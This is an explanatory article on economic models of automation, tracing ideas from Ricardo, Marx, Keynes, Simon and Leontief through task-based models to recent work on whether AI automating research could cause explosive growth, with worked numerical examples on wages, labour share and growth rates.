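# Economic models of automation and whether AI research could cause explosive growth

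## The ideas from growth economics that the argument uses

Economic models of automation use equations to describe what happens to output, wages and growth when machines take over people's work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Their model reaches a singularity, the date at which its quantities become infinite, within six years. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat AI as a continuation of past automation and find that US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

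Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Income doubles every 35 years at 2% growth and every 28 years at 2.5%. "Explosive growth" usually means growth far faster than either. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defines it as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. Optimists and sceptics use the same ideas from growth economics, most of them decades older than current AI systems.

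### Capital, labour and diminishing returns

A production function is an equation that gives the output an economy can make from a given quantity of inputs. The usual inputs are labour, meaning hours of work, and capital, meaning machines, buildings, computers and whatever else people make in order to produce other things. A common version is

Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Take 100 workers with 100 machines and set A to one, so that output is 100. Doubling the workers and the machines together doubles output to 200, since a firm can always build a copy of its factory across the road. Doubling only the machines raises output to 126. With 400 machines it is 159, and the same 100 workers need 800 machines, eight times the original number, before their output doubles. These are diminishing returns to capital: the second hundred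 machines add about a quarter of a unit each, while the last four hundred add about a tenth.

The A in the equation is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined capital and labour. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that capital and labour don't account for. If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, capital and labour account for about 1.7 percentage points of the growth (a third of 3 plus two thirds of 1), and the other 1.3 points are TFP growth. This remainder includes the effects of better methods and of everything else that isn't measured by counting machines and hours.

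The labour share is the part of output that workers receive as pay. If firms compete and pay each worker what the last one hired adds to output, the exponents in the equation equal the income shares, so workers receive about 67% of output and the owners of capital about 33%. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same 33% for capital today. They start from two regularities known as the Kaldor facts, after the economist Nicholas Kaldor. In industrial economies, output per head has grown at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share has stayed roughly constant. Explosive growth would break the first regularity, and in many of the models it also breaks the second.

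In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow worked out how diminishing returns affect an economy that saves a fixed fraction of its output and invests it in machines. Suppose the workforce grows by 2% a year. The stock of machines must then also grow by 2% a year to keep the number of machines per worker constant. While machines are scarce, savings are more than enough for this, so the number of machines per worker rises. But each additional machine per worker adds less output, and so less saving, while the saving needed to equip new workers rises in proportion to the number of machines each one gets. Eventually savings are just enough to keep the number of machines per worker constant, and output per worker stops growing.

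In the version above, with technology fixed, output per worker settles at the square root of the ratio of the savings rate to the growth rate of the workforce. A country that doubles its savings rate from 10% to 20% therefore ends up 41% richer per worker. Its output per worker grows faster during the transition, then levels off. Lasting growth in income per person in this model has to come from growth in A, which Solow treated as determined outside the economy.

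### Ideas and increasing returns

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) modeled improvements in A as the result of research that firms pay for because they expect a profit. He started from a difference between ideas and things. An idea here is a set of instructions for making or doing something, such as a design, a chemical formula or a computer program. Ideas are *non-rival*, meaning that one firm's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for every other firm. A machine is rival, and so is a skill, because the person who has it can only be in one place at a time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a finished design costs next to nothing.

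In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to produce it. The firm can double the storage it makes each year by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, because it can reuse the design. Suppose that 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive, which the same factory and workers could make in the same numbers. If the firm doubles all its inputs, including the engineering, it has two factories making 30-megabyte drives and produces three times as much storage.

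Doubling the rival inputs doubles output, so doubling them and improving the ideas as well must more than double it. (In the equation above, doubling K, L and A together quadruples output.) Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, points out that one more computer makes one worker more productive, but the first spreadsheet program could do that for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the stock per person.

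Increasing returns in this sense mean only that a larger economy is more productive than a smaller one. Whether growth speeds up depends on how hard it is to keep adding to the stock of ideas.

### The idea production function

Romer assumed that a fixed amount of research raises the stock of ideas by a fixed percentage each year. More research should then mean faster growth, permanently. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicts this prediction: the resources that countries put into research have grown enormously, and productivity growth has not risen to match. He proposed a modified equation, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, now apply to AI research. With a constant in front, it reads

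dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

and economists call it the idea production function. Its symbols are these:

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it per year. In models of AI research, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given AI capability.
- L is research effort. In the original setting it is the number of researchers, and no longer the whole workforce as in the production function.
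- δ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ, the parallel exponent, is the percentage by which the flow of ideas rises when research effort at one moment rises by 1%. If it is one, twice the researchers find twice as much. If it is a half, perhaps because many of them chase the same discovery, it takes four times the researchers to double the flow.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Many papers, including Jones's own earlier work, write φ for 1−β.

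Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ / A^β. More research effort raises this rate, while a larger stock of ideas lowers it, by more when β is larger. If β is zero, the stock has no effect on the growth rate, and the equation reduces to Romer's. If β is one, doubling the stock halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve, and if β is two, doubling the stock cuts that rate to a quarter.

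For any β above zero, steady growth therefore needs a growing number of researchers. If λ is one and β is two, for example, keeping technology growing at 2% a year makes the drag term, A squared, grow at about 4% a year, so research effort must also grow at about 4%. In general, if research effort grows at rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would still advance, but by a smaller percentage each year.

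The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times technology eventually doubles for each lasting doubling of research effort. In the example it is a half, so permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually raises technology by 41%. Jones reports estimates of β ranging from about a quarter for semiconductors to about three for the economy as a whole. He also points out that β need not stay constant. New ideas could be easy to find for a while and then hard, or the other way round.

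In the long run, the number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population, so the theory ties growth in income per person to population growth. Jones calls this result surprising and says economists still debate it. If software can do research, L depends on the number of chips and how well the software runs on them, and is no longer limited by the birth rate.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

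Whether technology accelerates depends on the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. This percentage determines whether each doubling of the stock takes less time than the last, the same time, or more.

If the number is zero, research adds the same amount every year however large the stock is, and growth is *linear*. A stock of 100 that gains 10 a year takes 10 years to double, then 20 years to double again, then 40, then 80. If the number is exactly one, the stock grows by the same percentage every year, and growth is *exponential*. At about 7% a year, each doubling takes 10 years. If the number is above one, the growth rate rises as the stock rises, and growth is *hyperbolic*. With a value of two, if the first doubling takes 10 years, the next three take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years. The total time approaches 20 years but never exceeds it, so the model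 predicts infinitely many doublings within 20 years. The point at which the stock becomes infinite is called the singularity.

Cunningham and colleagues call a total above one self-sustaining acceleration, provided that human labour, training compute and the other outside inputs stay fixed. In Jones's equation with a fixed number of researchers, the total is 1−β, so any β above zero rules out acceleration. A model with AI researchers has further channels, since better algorithms make better AI, which does more research, and each channel adds to the total. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the total can change as technology advances, so progress may accelerate for a few years and then slow down when some input runs short.

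Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, a population of robots doubles in the first year, triples in the second and so on, yet it is finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth also need not be fast by any given year. In a second calibration by Jones and Tonetti, in which the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but only around 2060. The title of the paper by Davidson and colleagues uses "explosive" to mean faster than exponential, whatever the rate. By the 2021 definition, an economy growing at a constant 30% a year would be explosive even though its growth is only exponential.

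### The elasticity of substitution

The inputs so far have been few and simple, but real production and research combine many kinds of work, and AI may do some of them long before others. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how far an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of another. It is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

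Gas and coal are substitutes for a power company that has both kinds of plant. If gas gets 1% cheaper relative to coal and the company responds by using 2% more gas relative to coal, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is two. Designing a drug and testing it on patients are complements, so σ is below one. Making designs cheaper does little for patients while trials remain scarce.

The size of σ makes an enormous difference once one input becomes very plentiful. Take two inputs of equal weight and multiply the supply of one by a hundred:

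| σ | Output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 |

In the last row, even an infinite supply of the plentiful input would only double output, because the scarce input limits it. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks in such an economy weak links, and their slow growth path depends on σ being well below one.

σ also governs who gets paid. When it is below one, an input that becomes plentiful gets so much cheaper that its share of income falls. When σ is above one, the share rises. At exactly one, as in the production function with the exponents of a third and two thirds, the shares never move. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity between capital and labour at no more than one today, and then consider what would follow if AI and robots made machines perfect substitutes for people. Machines could then build more machines without any help, diminishing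 returns to capital would disappear, and the accumulation that ran out of steam in Solow's standard case could drive exponential growth with no new ideas at all. (Solow had himself noted that a sufficiently productive economy could pile up capital per worker without limit.) The labour share would dwindle. If workers and machines each produce 100 units at the start, and the machines' output then doubles three times, labour's part of the total goes from 50% to 33%, 20% and 11%.

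The meaning of σ therefore depends on which inputs it refers to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes *within* a task, so a task can pass entirely from one to the other, but σ *between* tasks is below one. The economy-wide elasticity between capital and labour is a third quantity, because firms automate more tasks when wages rise. Measuring that elasticity is not enough to determine how much the tasks that machines still cannot do would limit output.

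## Machines and labour from Ricardo to Leontief

Economists were arguing about machines and wages long before they had production functions. The best-known early text on the subject is a retraction by David Ricardo, a London stockbroker turned economist. He had long believed that labour-saving machinery benefited everyone, apart from some inconvenience while workers and capital moved between trades. In "On Machinery", a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he still believed this of landlords and capitalists, but he now thought that machinery could seriously harm workers.

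Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works, traces Ricardo's change of mind about machinery in his *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. The earlier editions of the book had not discussed machinery's effect on labour, but Ricardo had defended machinery in Parliament in 1819. In 1820 he wrote to the Scottish economist John Ramsay McCulloch that it never reduced the demand for labour. McCulloch had just published the opposite opinion, but Ricardo persuaded him, and in March 1821 he defended his new position in the *Edinburgh Review*. Two months later the third edition went on sale, and in it Ricardo argued that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. McCulloch protested bitterly, and Ricardo answered that his new conclusions seemed to him as demonstrable as geometry.

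### Ricardo's example

Ricardo's employer is a farmer who also manufactures necessities. He has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in what is usually called the wage fund, a stock of food and other necessities from which he pays his workers. In an ordinary year the workers produce goods worth £15,000. He uses £13,000 to replace the wage fund and consumes the remaining £2,000, a profit of 10% on his capital. Then he has half his workers spend a year building a machine.

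| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Wage fund at the start | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

During the year of building, every worker still has a job and the employer still pays out £13,000 in wages. But at the end of the year the employer has only £7,500 of food and necessaries, because half the workers were building the machine. He takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is still 10%, but the wage fund has shrunk by £7,500, the value of the machine. At unchanged wages, 58% of the workers lose their jobs.

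Ricardo calls the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce. He says he had wrongly assumed that the gross always rises when the net does. The employer cares about the net, but the number of people he can support depends on the gross.

One weakness of the example is that the employer ends up with the same £2,000 and so has no obvious reason to build the machine. Ricardo answers that the first users of a machine earn extra profits until competition lowers prices, after which the same £2,000 buys more. The example also depends on the whole cost of the machine coming out of the wage fund in a single year. Ricardo admits that he assumed a sudden discovery to make the principle clear. He says that real improvements arrive gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings.

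Ricardo adds a case that doesn't require output to fall. A farmer with a hundred workers finds that the food for fifty of them could instead feed horses, which would give him a larger crop. Total output may rise while the demand for labour falls, because food that supported workers now supports horses.

Ricardo was more hopeful about the long run. Cheaper goods would let employers save more from the same income, and he expected these annual savings soon to exceed the output first lost. The demand for labour would then recover, though it would always grow more slowly than capital. He opposed any attempt to discourage machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

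### The compensation debate

McCulloch's position became known as the compensation theory, which holds that the machines that displace workers also create the means of re-employing them. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say had made an early version of this argument, saying that printing put copyists out of work but made books so cheap that the trade soon employed more people than copying had. According to the theory, lower prices let customers buy more of the product or spend the money they save on something else. Higher profits let employers invest more and so hire more workers, and building the machines also creates jobs.

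Ricardo illustrates the price channel when he describes his former opinion. If machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings but people buy only twice as many, half the stocking-makers lose their jobs. But the capital that employed them still exists, and its owner will want to use it to make something else. He will find buyers because, as Adam Smith had said, the desire for comforts has no limit, unlike the desire for food.

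Karl Marx attacked the theory in a section of *Capital* (1867), *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*. In his example, a carpet factory employs 100 workers at £30 a year each, spending £3,000 on wages and £3,000 on raw material. The owner dismisses 50 workers and spends their £1,500 on machinery. His capital is still £6,000, but only a quarter of it now pays wages, and none is left to rehire the other 50. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would cover wages for about 16 of them. But he could hire fewer than that, because part of the £500 would have to buy materials and machines. If he divided it in the same proportions as the rest of his capital, about £136 would go on wages, enough for four workers.

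Marx also answers the arguments for the other channels. The £1,500 spent on machinery employs fewer people than it did as wages, because it also covers the machine-maker's materials and profit. A machine needs no replacement until it wears out, so machine-builders stay employed only if one manufacturer after another replaces workers with machines. The dismissed carpet-makers stop buying £1,500 worth of food and clothing, and the people who supplied them may lose their jobs as well. New investment may eventually create jobs for the carpet-makers, but they know only one trade and must compete with young people entering the workforce.

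Marx's calculation leaves out the later years. If the machine lasts ten years, it costs £150 a year in wear, and the factory makes the same carpets for £1,350 a year less than before. Either the owner keeps that money or competition forces him to pass it on to customers, and whoever receives it can spend or invest it. Marx accepts much of this. He agrees that machinery can raise employment in other industries, since more cloth requires more cotton, cheaper production brings new luxuries, and growing trade needs ships and docks. He objects to the claims that re-employment is automatic and that the capital that used to pay the workers re-employs them.

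Marx also accepted Ricardo's central point. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, he credits Ricardo with stating "consistently and ruthlessly" that capitalist production succeeds when the surplus grows, even if total output falls.

Both outcomes are possible, so the dispute is about when each occurs. Compensation requires that the gains be spent or invested at home on things that still take labour to make, and that the displaced workers be able to do that work. Lasting harm requires machinery to absorb funds that would otherwise have paid wages, or sales to grow more slowly than output per worker, with too little new investment to make up the difference.

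### What happened in Britain

Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) compares British wages with output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46%, while the real wage, meaning pay adjusted for prices, rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and the real wage 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

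The outcome was closer to Ricardo's case of the horses, in which output grows and most of the gain goes to owners, than to his main example, because total output did not fall. His long-run claim also looks right in outline. Allen argues that new technology raised the return to capital and that the owners invested their profits, which later helped to raise wages. But Ricardo expected savings to make up the loss "soon", and the pause lasted about sixty years, longer than a working life.

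It is uncertain how much of the pause was due to machines, because Britain was also at war with France for much of the period, food was expensive, and the population was growing quickly. The wage figures are also disputed. Gregory Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, used builders' pay and different prices and found larger gains.

Nobody measured unemployment at the time, but work as a whole did not disappear. The population of England and Wales grew from about 9 million in 1801 to 20 million in 1861, and Marx counts roughly 8 million people with an occupation in the 1861 census. Five new industries, including railways, gas and photography, employed only 94,145 of them, while textile factories employed 642,607 and domestic service 1,208,648. Marx called the servants modern domestic slaves. Ricardo had listed hiring more "menial servants" among the ways richer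 owners would re-employ the poor.

Marx also describes how two machines had opposite effects on the hand-loom weavers. Spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, so weavers had full-time work and their earnings rose. More people took up weaving, until the power loom destroyed the trade. (Marx's figure of 800,000 weavers is well above later estimates.) A machine that does one stage of production raises demand for workers at the next stage for as long as that stage still needs them.

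### Keynes on technological unemployment

John Maynard Keynes returned to the question during the slump, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes expected new uses to catch up and called it a "temporary phase of maladjustment".

Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. His prediction has held up well. At the 2% a year that the United States has averaged, income rises about sevenfold in a hundred years.

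Keynes also thought that people would take much of the gain as leisure, and that a fifteen-hour week might be enough. He had some grounds for this, since the average American working week fell from over 70 hours in the 1880s to 42 by the start of the Second World War, according to the later economist Wassily Leontief. But Robert Skidelsky notes in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* that hours stopped falling in the 1980s, which he blames on the well-off taking most of the later gains. Keynes's essay suggests another possible reason. He distinguished absolute needs, which people can satisfy, from the desire to be better off than others, which may have no limit. If that desire is strong enough, people keep working long hours however rich they become.

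### Simon on comparative advantage

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, asked what work would be left for people by 1985. He answered that people would keep their greatest advantage in general problem-solving, in using their senses and hands flexibly, and in walking over rough ground to wherever those abilities were needed (quoted in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*).

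The principle of comparative advantage is that workers should do what they are relatively best at, even if a machine is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or clean two rooms, and a person can check ten invoices or clean one room. Using the machine to clean a room means giving up 50 checked invoices, while using the person means giving up only ten. So if machine time is scarce, the person should clean. The person then has something useful to do, but may not be paid well. If the machine rents for $4 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than $2 to clean a room.

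Simon dealt with pay in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). The economist Joshua Gans sets out the model in Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). The economy produces a single good, which people can consume or use as capital. Competition makes the cost of a unit equal to its price, which is one:

w a + (1 + r) b = 1

Here w is the wage, r is the interest rate, and a and b are the labour and capital needed per unit. If the interest rate is 10% and a unit takes 0.7 hours of labour and 0.4 of capital, capital costs 0.44 including interest. That leaves 0.56 for the workers, or 0.80 an hour. Then someone invents a method that takes 0.5 hours and 0.5 of capital. At the old wage it costs 0.95 a unit, so employers adopt it and compete for workers until the wage reaches 0.90. The hourly wage has risen even though labour's share of each unit has fallen from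 56% to 45%.

This works because the interest rate stays the same. Simon recognised an exception, in which a method that needs more capital could make capital scarce and raise the interest rate sharply. In the example, wages fall below their starting level if the interest rate goes above 20%, and at 30% they are 0.70. Ricardo's machine harmed workers in a similar way, by using up capital that would have paid wages. In a comment on Gans's article, the economist Ben Moll reports that he and two colleagues overturn Simon's result by assuming that the supply of capital is less than perfectly elastic, so that more capital is available only at a higher return.

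The result also requires every method to use some labour. If machines could make a unit on their own from 0.8 units of capital, that capital would return 25%, and nobody would lend to an employer of people for less. Under the original method, the wage would fall from 0.80 to about 0.71.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books (1966), Simon defended his book against the economist Robert Heilbroner, who feared long-run unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon pointed out that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress, and concluded that institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. He was right that mass unemployment wasn't imminent, but he expected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which would have required growth of about 3.5% a year, well above the usual American rate.

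### Leontief's horses

Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, argued that computers affect workers differently from earlier machines. He made his case in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Earlier machines replaced muscle and so increased the need for people to guide them, which he thought was why wages rose for two centuries. He argued that computers replace this guidance too, so any worker who follows specific instructions can in principle be replaced. He expected human labour to lose its importance, as horses had when tractors replaced them.

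Lower wages would only delay this. A farmer who cut his horses' oats could put off buying a tractor, but tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of feed. Leontief thought human wages could not be cut far either. He accepted that employment was growing in services, but much of this growth came from a shift in what people buy, which must slow once services make up most of output. He predicted that automation would then push down real wages and labour's share of income. He proposed combining shorter working hours with payments to households from outside the labour market.

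Leontief also warned against using output per worker as a sign that labour is doing well. If an exchange with 1,500 telephone operators installs automatic switchboards and handles the same number of calls, output per operator rises with each dismissal and becomes infinite when the last one leaves. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) gives a similar example in which the harvest per horse rises steadily while tractors replace the horses.

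Gans's account of Simon suggests one difference between workers and horses. Breeders produced horses for the market, so when demand fell, the number of horses soon fell too. The human workforce doesn't adjust in this way. In Simon's model, labour receives the gains from better technology because it is the only input whose quantity is fixed. But a fixed supply helps workers only while production still needs them. *The Race Between Man and Machine* argues that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. Simply expecting new industries to employ everyone is a much weaker reply because, as Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out, someone could have said the same of horses a century ago.

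Leontief's forecast has not come true so far. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but has mostly been far lower since, and that median real wages have not fallen. But the essay also cautions that horses were still indispensable on farms, in transport and in war in 1910, after decades of rapid industrial progress, and that by 1960 the US horse population had fallen by 85%.

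Simon's list of human strengths and Leontief's rule about specific instructions are both rough descriptions of what machines can take over. Neither gives the share of work involved or shows how that share changes as machines get cheaper and wages rise. Economists needed a formal model of tasks to work that out. The older accounts also left invention to people. Marx saw that machines were beginning to build other machines, but to human designs. Leontief thought creative imagination, which he considered essential to science, was the one faculty that machines seemed unable to replace. In 1965, the year of Simon's book, the mathematician I. J. Good had described a machine that could design better machines, but neither Simon's wage equation nor Leontief's comparison with horses allowed for one.

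## How task models describe automation

In task models, output comes from many separate tasks, and automation means that machines take over some of them from people. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) introduces these models with the example of a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing to make, but also accounting, transport and sales. A production function with capital and labour as its only inputs cannot show automation directly. It allows machines or workers to become more productive at everything, whereas a welding robot only adds welding to the tasks machines can do.

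### From tasks to a production function

Trammell and Korinek trace task models to Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). In Zeira's model, either people or a machine can do a task, and firms use the machine when it is cheaper. Suppose a worker packs 40 boxes an hour for $20, or 50 cents a box, and a machine packs 100 boxes an hour and rents for $60, or 60 cents a box. The firm keeps the worker, but it switches if the rent drops below $50 or the wage rises above $24. Firms may therefore adopt a machine in a rich country, where wages are high, but not in a poor one. Rising wages can also cause automation without any new invention. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do a job, rising wages will eventually make it worth using, however expensive it is.

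To get from single tasks to the whole economy, suppose that total output is the geometric average of the output of all tasks, which is the case where σ between tasks equals one. Machines do a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest. One machine or one worker produces one unit of any task they can do. If there are K machines, spread evenly, each automated task gets K/f of them. Each remaining task gets L/(1−f) workers. The average is then

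Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

which is K^f L^(1−f) multiplied by a number between one and two that depends only on f. The exponent on capital, which economists usually infer from capital's share of income, is here the automated share. On this reading, an exponent of a third means that machines do a third of the tasks.

Now let f rise from 0.3 to 0.5 in an economy with 100 workers:

| Machines | Output, f = 0.3 | Output, f = 0.5 | Wage, f = 0.3 | Wage, f = 0.5 |
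|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 227 | 283 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| 400 | 279 | 400 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 800 | 344 | 566 | 2.41 | 2.83 |

Output rises in every row, but workers' share of it drops from 70% to 50%, so their pay rises only if output grows by more than 40%. Their pay falls by 11% with 200 machines, barely changes with 400, and rises by 18% with 800.

Automation also weakens diminishing returns to capital. Doubling the number of machines adds 23% to output when the automated share, f, is 0.3 and 41% when it is 0.5. This raises growth over time. If technology improves by 1.3% a year and investment keeps the number of machines growing in line with output, output per worker grows at 1.3% divided by 1−f. That is 1.9% a year when f is 0.3 and 2.6% when it is 0.5.

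### Routine and non-routine tasks

Zeira's rule applies only to tasks that a machine can do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed a way to identify the tasks that computers could do. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following a programmer's explicit rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel line or moving a windscreen into place in a car factory. A task is non-routine if nobody understands well enough how people do it to write the rules. Their examples include driving through city traffic, reading a scrawled cheque, solving novel problems and forming persuasive arguments. Leontief had a similar idea, that computers could replace anyone who follows specific instructions, but Autor, Levy and Murnane put it in a form they could test.

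In one task model, computers are perfect substitutes for people in routine tasks. As computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls and workers move into non-routine work. Cheaper routine work also makes non-routine work more valuable, as when a quick search of past cases improves a lawyer's research. The model predicts that industries with a lot of routine work will buy the most computers and shift their workers furthest towards non-routine tasks. Demand for graduates should rise, since they have an advantage in those tasks.

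Autor and colleagues tested this by matching official descriptions of what American jobs involve with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more work that involved analysis or dealing with others. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest, and it was negligible in the 1960s, before computers were common. It also appeared among workers with the same level of education, so rising education is unlikely to have caused it. Autor and colleagues estimate that the model can explain 60% of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998.

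The authors wrote that non-routine tasks resisted computers "at present", but AI now does all four of the examples above at least in part. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and software reads handwriting. As examples of AI solving novel problems, Jones and Tonetti cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and language models that write computer code. Trammell and Korinek list studies of AI in legal analysis, advertising and other writing, all of which can involve persuasion. Those studies mostly measure people working with AI, so they are evidence only that AI does part of the job.

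The old limit on what computers could do no longer holds, because the new systems learn from examples and nobody has to write down the rules. The 2003 paper mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology that had so far mattered little. Robots have been slower to take over physical work. The routine-task hypothesis still explains how computers affected jobs before 2000, but it is no longer a good guide to what machines can't do.

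### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

If automation were the only kind of technical change, people would have fewer and fewer tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo add the creation of new tasks, building on their earlier paper, *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018). Total pay equals output multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation raises output because firms can do a task more cheaply, and this increases demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Automation also lowers labour's share because people do fewer of the tasks (the displacement effect). New tasks that people do better than machines raise both output and labour's share, and the gain in labour's share is called the reinstatement effect.

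American farming in the nineteenth century shows all of these. Horse-powered reapers and harvesters cut labour's share of farm output from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. But production moved towards industry, which used more labour, and new factory and clerical jobs raised labour's share of industrial output from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Overall demand for labour grew. More recently, about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

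Without new tasks, automation lowers wages whenever displacement outweighs the productivity effect. When σ is one, the condition is easy to work out. Let w be what a worker costs and r what a machine costs for the same amount of work. Automating another 1% of all tasks raises output by about ln(w/r) per cent, where ln is the natural logarithm, and reduces labour's share by about 1/(1−f) per cent. Wages rise only if

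ln(w/r) > 1/(1−f)

When machines do 30% of the tasks, a worker must cost at least 4.2 times as much as the machine for wages to rise. The minimum ratio rises to 7.4 at 50% and about 150 at 80%.

So the machines that harm workers most are those only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies", and give the example of automated customer service, which replaces staff but does the job badly enough that it saves little. A machine far cheaper than the staff would raise output, and therefore demand for other workers, by much more. A technology's effects can also vary by place. Robots appear to have reduced demand for labour in the parts of the United States that adopted them, but seem to have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce.

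Acemoglu and Restrepo then use the framework to account for total US pay per capita since 1947. They can't observe tasks directly, so they take the change in labour's share in each industry and subtract the part that changes in the cost of labour and capital would explain. They treat an unexplained fall as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement.

| Per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
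|---|---|---|
| Growth of total pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the earlier period, new tasks almost exactly offset automation. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, and over thirty years the difference reduced demand for labour by about 10%. The slowdown in productivity growth accounts for even more of the change. So-so automation would produce both faster displacement and weak productivity growth, but the method can't rule out other explanations. It assumes competitive markets, so if firms gained market power and kept more of their revenue as profit, it would count the result as automation.

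### Wages as automation nears completion

The condition for wages to rise gets harder to meet as f grows. Wages can still rise if investment makes machines so plentiful that w/r grows too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task people can.

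One model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assumes that the computation required for the most demanding task machines can do grows exponentially. The model has no new tasks because it divides work into very small pieces that never change. Writing prompts for AI, for example, is a new job that combines old abilities such as writing, reading and judging a result. Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, has limits, because once machines match the abilities people bring to any task, they can do the new tasks as well.

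As automation advances, machines spread over more tasks and people crowd into fewer. The number of machines per automated task equals the number of people per remaining task once the automated share reaches K/(K+L), or 91% if there are ten machines for every worker. Beyond that point, output is higher if some people work on tasks that machines can also do, and everyone then earns only what it costs to rent a machine. The threshold doesn't depend on σ. For example, with ten machines per worker and σ at 0.2, wages climb until machines do about 83% of the tasks, then fall by about 85%.

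Investment raises the threshold, so the outcome depends on speed. Suppose there is always some harder task left, and the share that only people can do shrinks at a constant rate. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the long-run results are as follows:

- If the share shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year. Faster automation means faster wage growth, up to a peak when the share shrinks by 9% a year.
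- Between 9% and 18% a year, wages still grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes, because investment can't supply enough machines.
- Above 18%, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

The 18% long-run growth rate of capital depends on the assumption that a fully automated economy produces output worth half the value of its machines every year. If the figure were lower, slower automation would be enough to leave workers worse off.

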